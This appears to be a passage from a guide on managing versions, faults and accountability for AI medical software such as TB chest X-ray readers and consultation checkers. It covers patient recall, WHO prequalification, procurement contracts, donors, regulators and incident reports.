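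The balance is different for other tools. When retinal software fails, clinics can still screen patients by sending photographs to a human grader, as the Thai nurses did before they had Google's tool. Patients may have to wait weeks for a result, though, and some will not come back for it. A consultation checker is the easiest tool to switch off, because officers can carry on seeing patients as before and the Kenyan trial could not show that patients fared worse without it. If a checker starts to give dangerous advice, a clinic has little reason to keep it running during the investigation.

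Fixing the fault does not help the people the software has already cleared. The programme should run their stored X-rays through the corrected software and call back anyone who now scores above the threshold. It can do this only if it has kept each image with the patient's contact details, the score and the software version.

A weekly check of stored images limits how many patients a faulty software change harms. In a programme with about 22 cases a month, a change that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70% causes four or five more missed cases each month. It will have harmed about one person if staff discover it within a week, compared with 13 if they discover it after three months.

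### Who is responsible for what

WHO assesses CAD products, but it cannot assess every new version as it is released. The evidence for its 2021 recommendation included version 6 of CAD4TB and version 2 of qXR, and Qin and colleagues report that newer versions of both were already on sale at the time of their study. The later round began with an open call to manufacturers in 2024. FIND tested the products, an advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025, and WHO announced the six approved products that June, according to the announcement reprinted by EATG. A product with yearly releases could have changed by the time its approval was announced. Buyers should ask which version WHO assessed and whether it is the one on offer.

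Manufacturers have the most detailed duties, at least on paper. WHO's 2024 draft specification asks any company that wants its CAD product prequalified to provide:

- a log of versions, with the changes in each and the version used in every test;
- a reason why evidence from an older version still applies to the current one;
- a plan for keeping the product safe and accurate after sale;
- a list of incidents and corrective actions, with their causes and rates in each country;
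- a list of known faults that it has not fixed.

The draft also says that user instructions should cover anything needed for safe use after a version change. Manufacturers should have a system for handling feedback even in countries with no rules of their own on monitoring devices after sale. WHO checks compliance through audits.

Most of this information goes from the manufacturer to WHO, so a clinic cannot count on seeing it. But a compliant company already has a description of every change and could send customers a copy with almost no extra work. A programme should be suspicious of a supplier that refuses.

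Buyers can write these expectations into the contract. The Stop TB Partnership advises programmes to make sure that new versions cost nothing extra. Its purchasing arm, the Global Drug Facility, includes updates in the support packages it sells with CAD4TB and InferRead DR Chest. These packages expire, however, and when the guide came out, an extension with three years' maintenance cost $11,475 for CAD4TB and $522 for InferRead. A programme with a "perpetual" licence may therefore have to pay for corrections after its support package expires. The contract should also cover notice of updates, the right to delay them, access to both the old and new versions during testing, and prompt warning of faults found elsewhere.

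Somebody also has to reject versions that fail. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, outside testers first sent a product back because it lacked a required label and used colours that were hard to see on radiologists' monitors. They then returned it again because its accuracy was below the agreed limit, and the developer spent a month improving it. A national tuberculosis programme could test each update for all its clinics on one collection of X-rays and reject versions that fail, which would be far cheaper than having each district test every update.

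Donors can pay for checks that a programme would otherwise cut. TB REACH, the Stop TB Partnership's grant scheme, combines payment by results with outside monitoring. A donor that pays by the number of cases found should also fund random tests of people with low scores, because missed cases do not appear in that number. Donors also influence how early a tool spreads. Okumu (2026), in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete. The first large study of AI Consult attracted wide attention because it found that the tool reduced errors. Months later, a trial left the tool's effect on patients uncertain. A donor could reasonably release money in stages and make later payments depend on local results.

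National regulators decide which medical devices can be sold and are the natural place to report harm. They include the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation in India, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board in Kenya, the Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority, Nigeria's National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control, and the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority. A clinic should ask its regulator whether a consultation checker counts as a medical device before installing it, because the answer may determine who has to report a fault and to whom.

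The health programme keeps the duties that depend on local knowledge: setting the threshold, monitoring accuracy and deciding when to stop using the tool. It should assign them to a named person, with a deputy, and clinic staff should be able to reach one of the two on any working day. The named person should report serious faults to both the manufacturer and the regulator, since a manufacturer that hears from only one clinic may blame the clinic.

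A good report states the software version, the threshold, the time, what the tool showed and what staff did next. These details are easy to lose. After the infant's death in Penda's 2025 study, for example, it was unclear whether the officer had seen the tool's advice. A clinic can prevent that uncertainty if its record system logs when each alert appears on screen and when the officer closes it.
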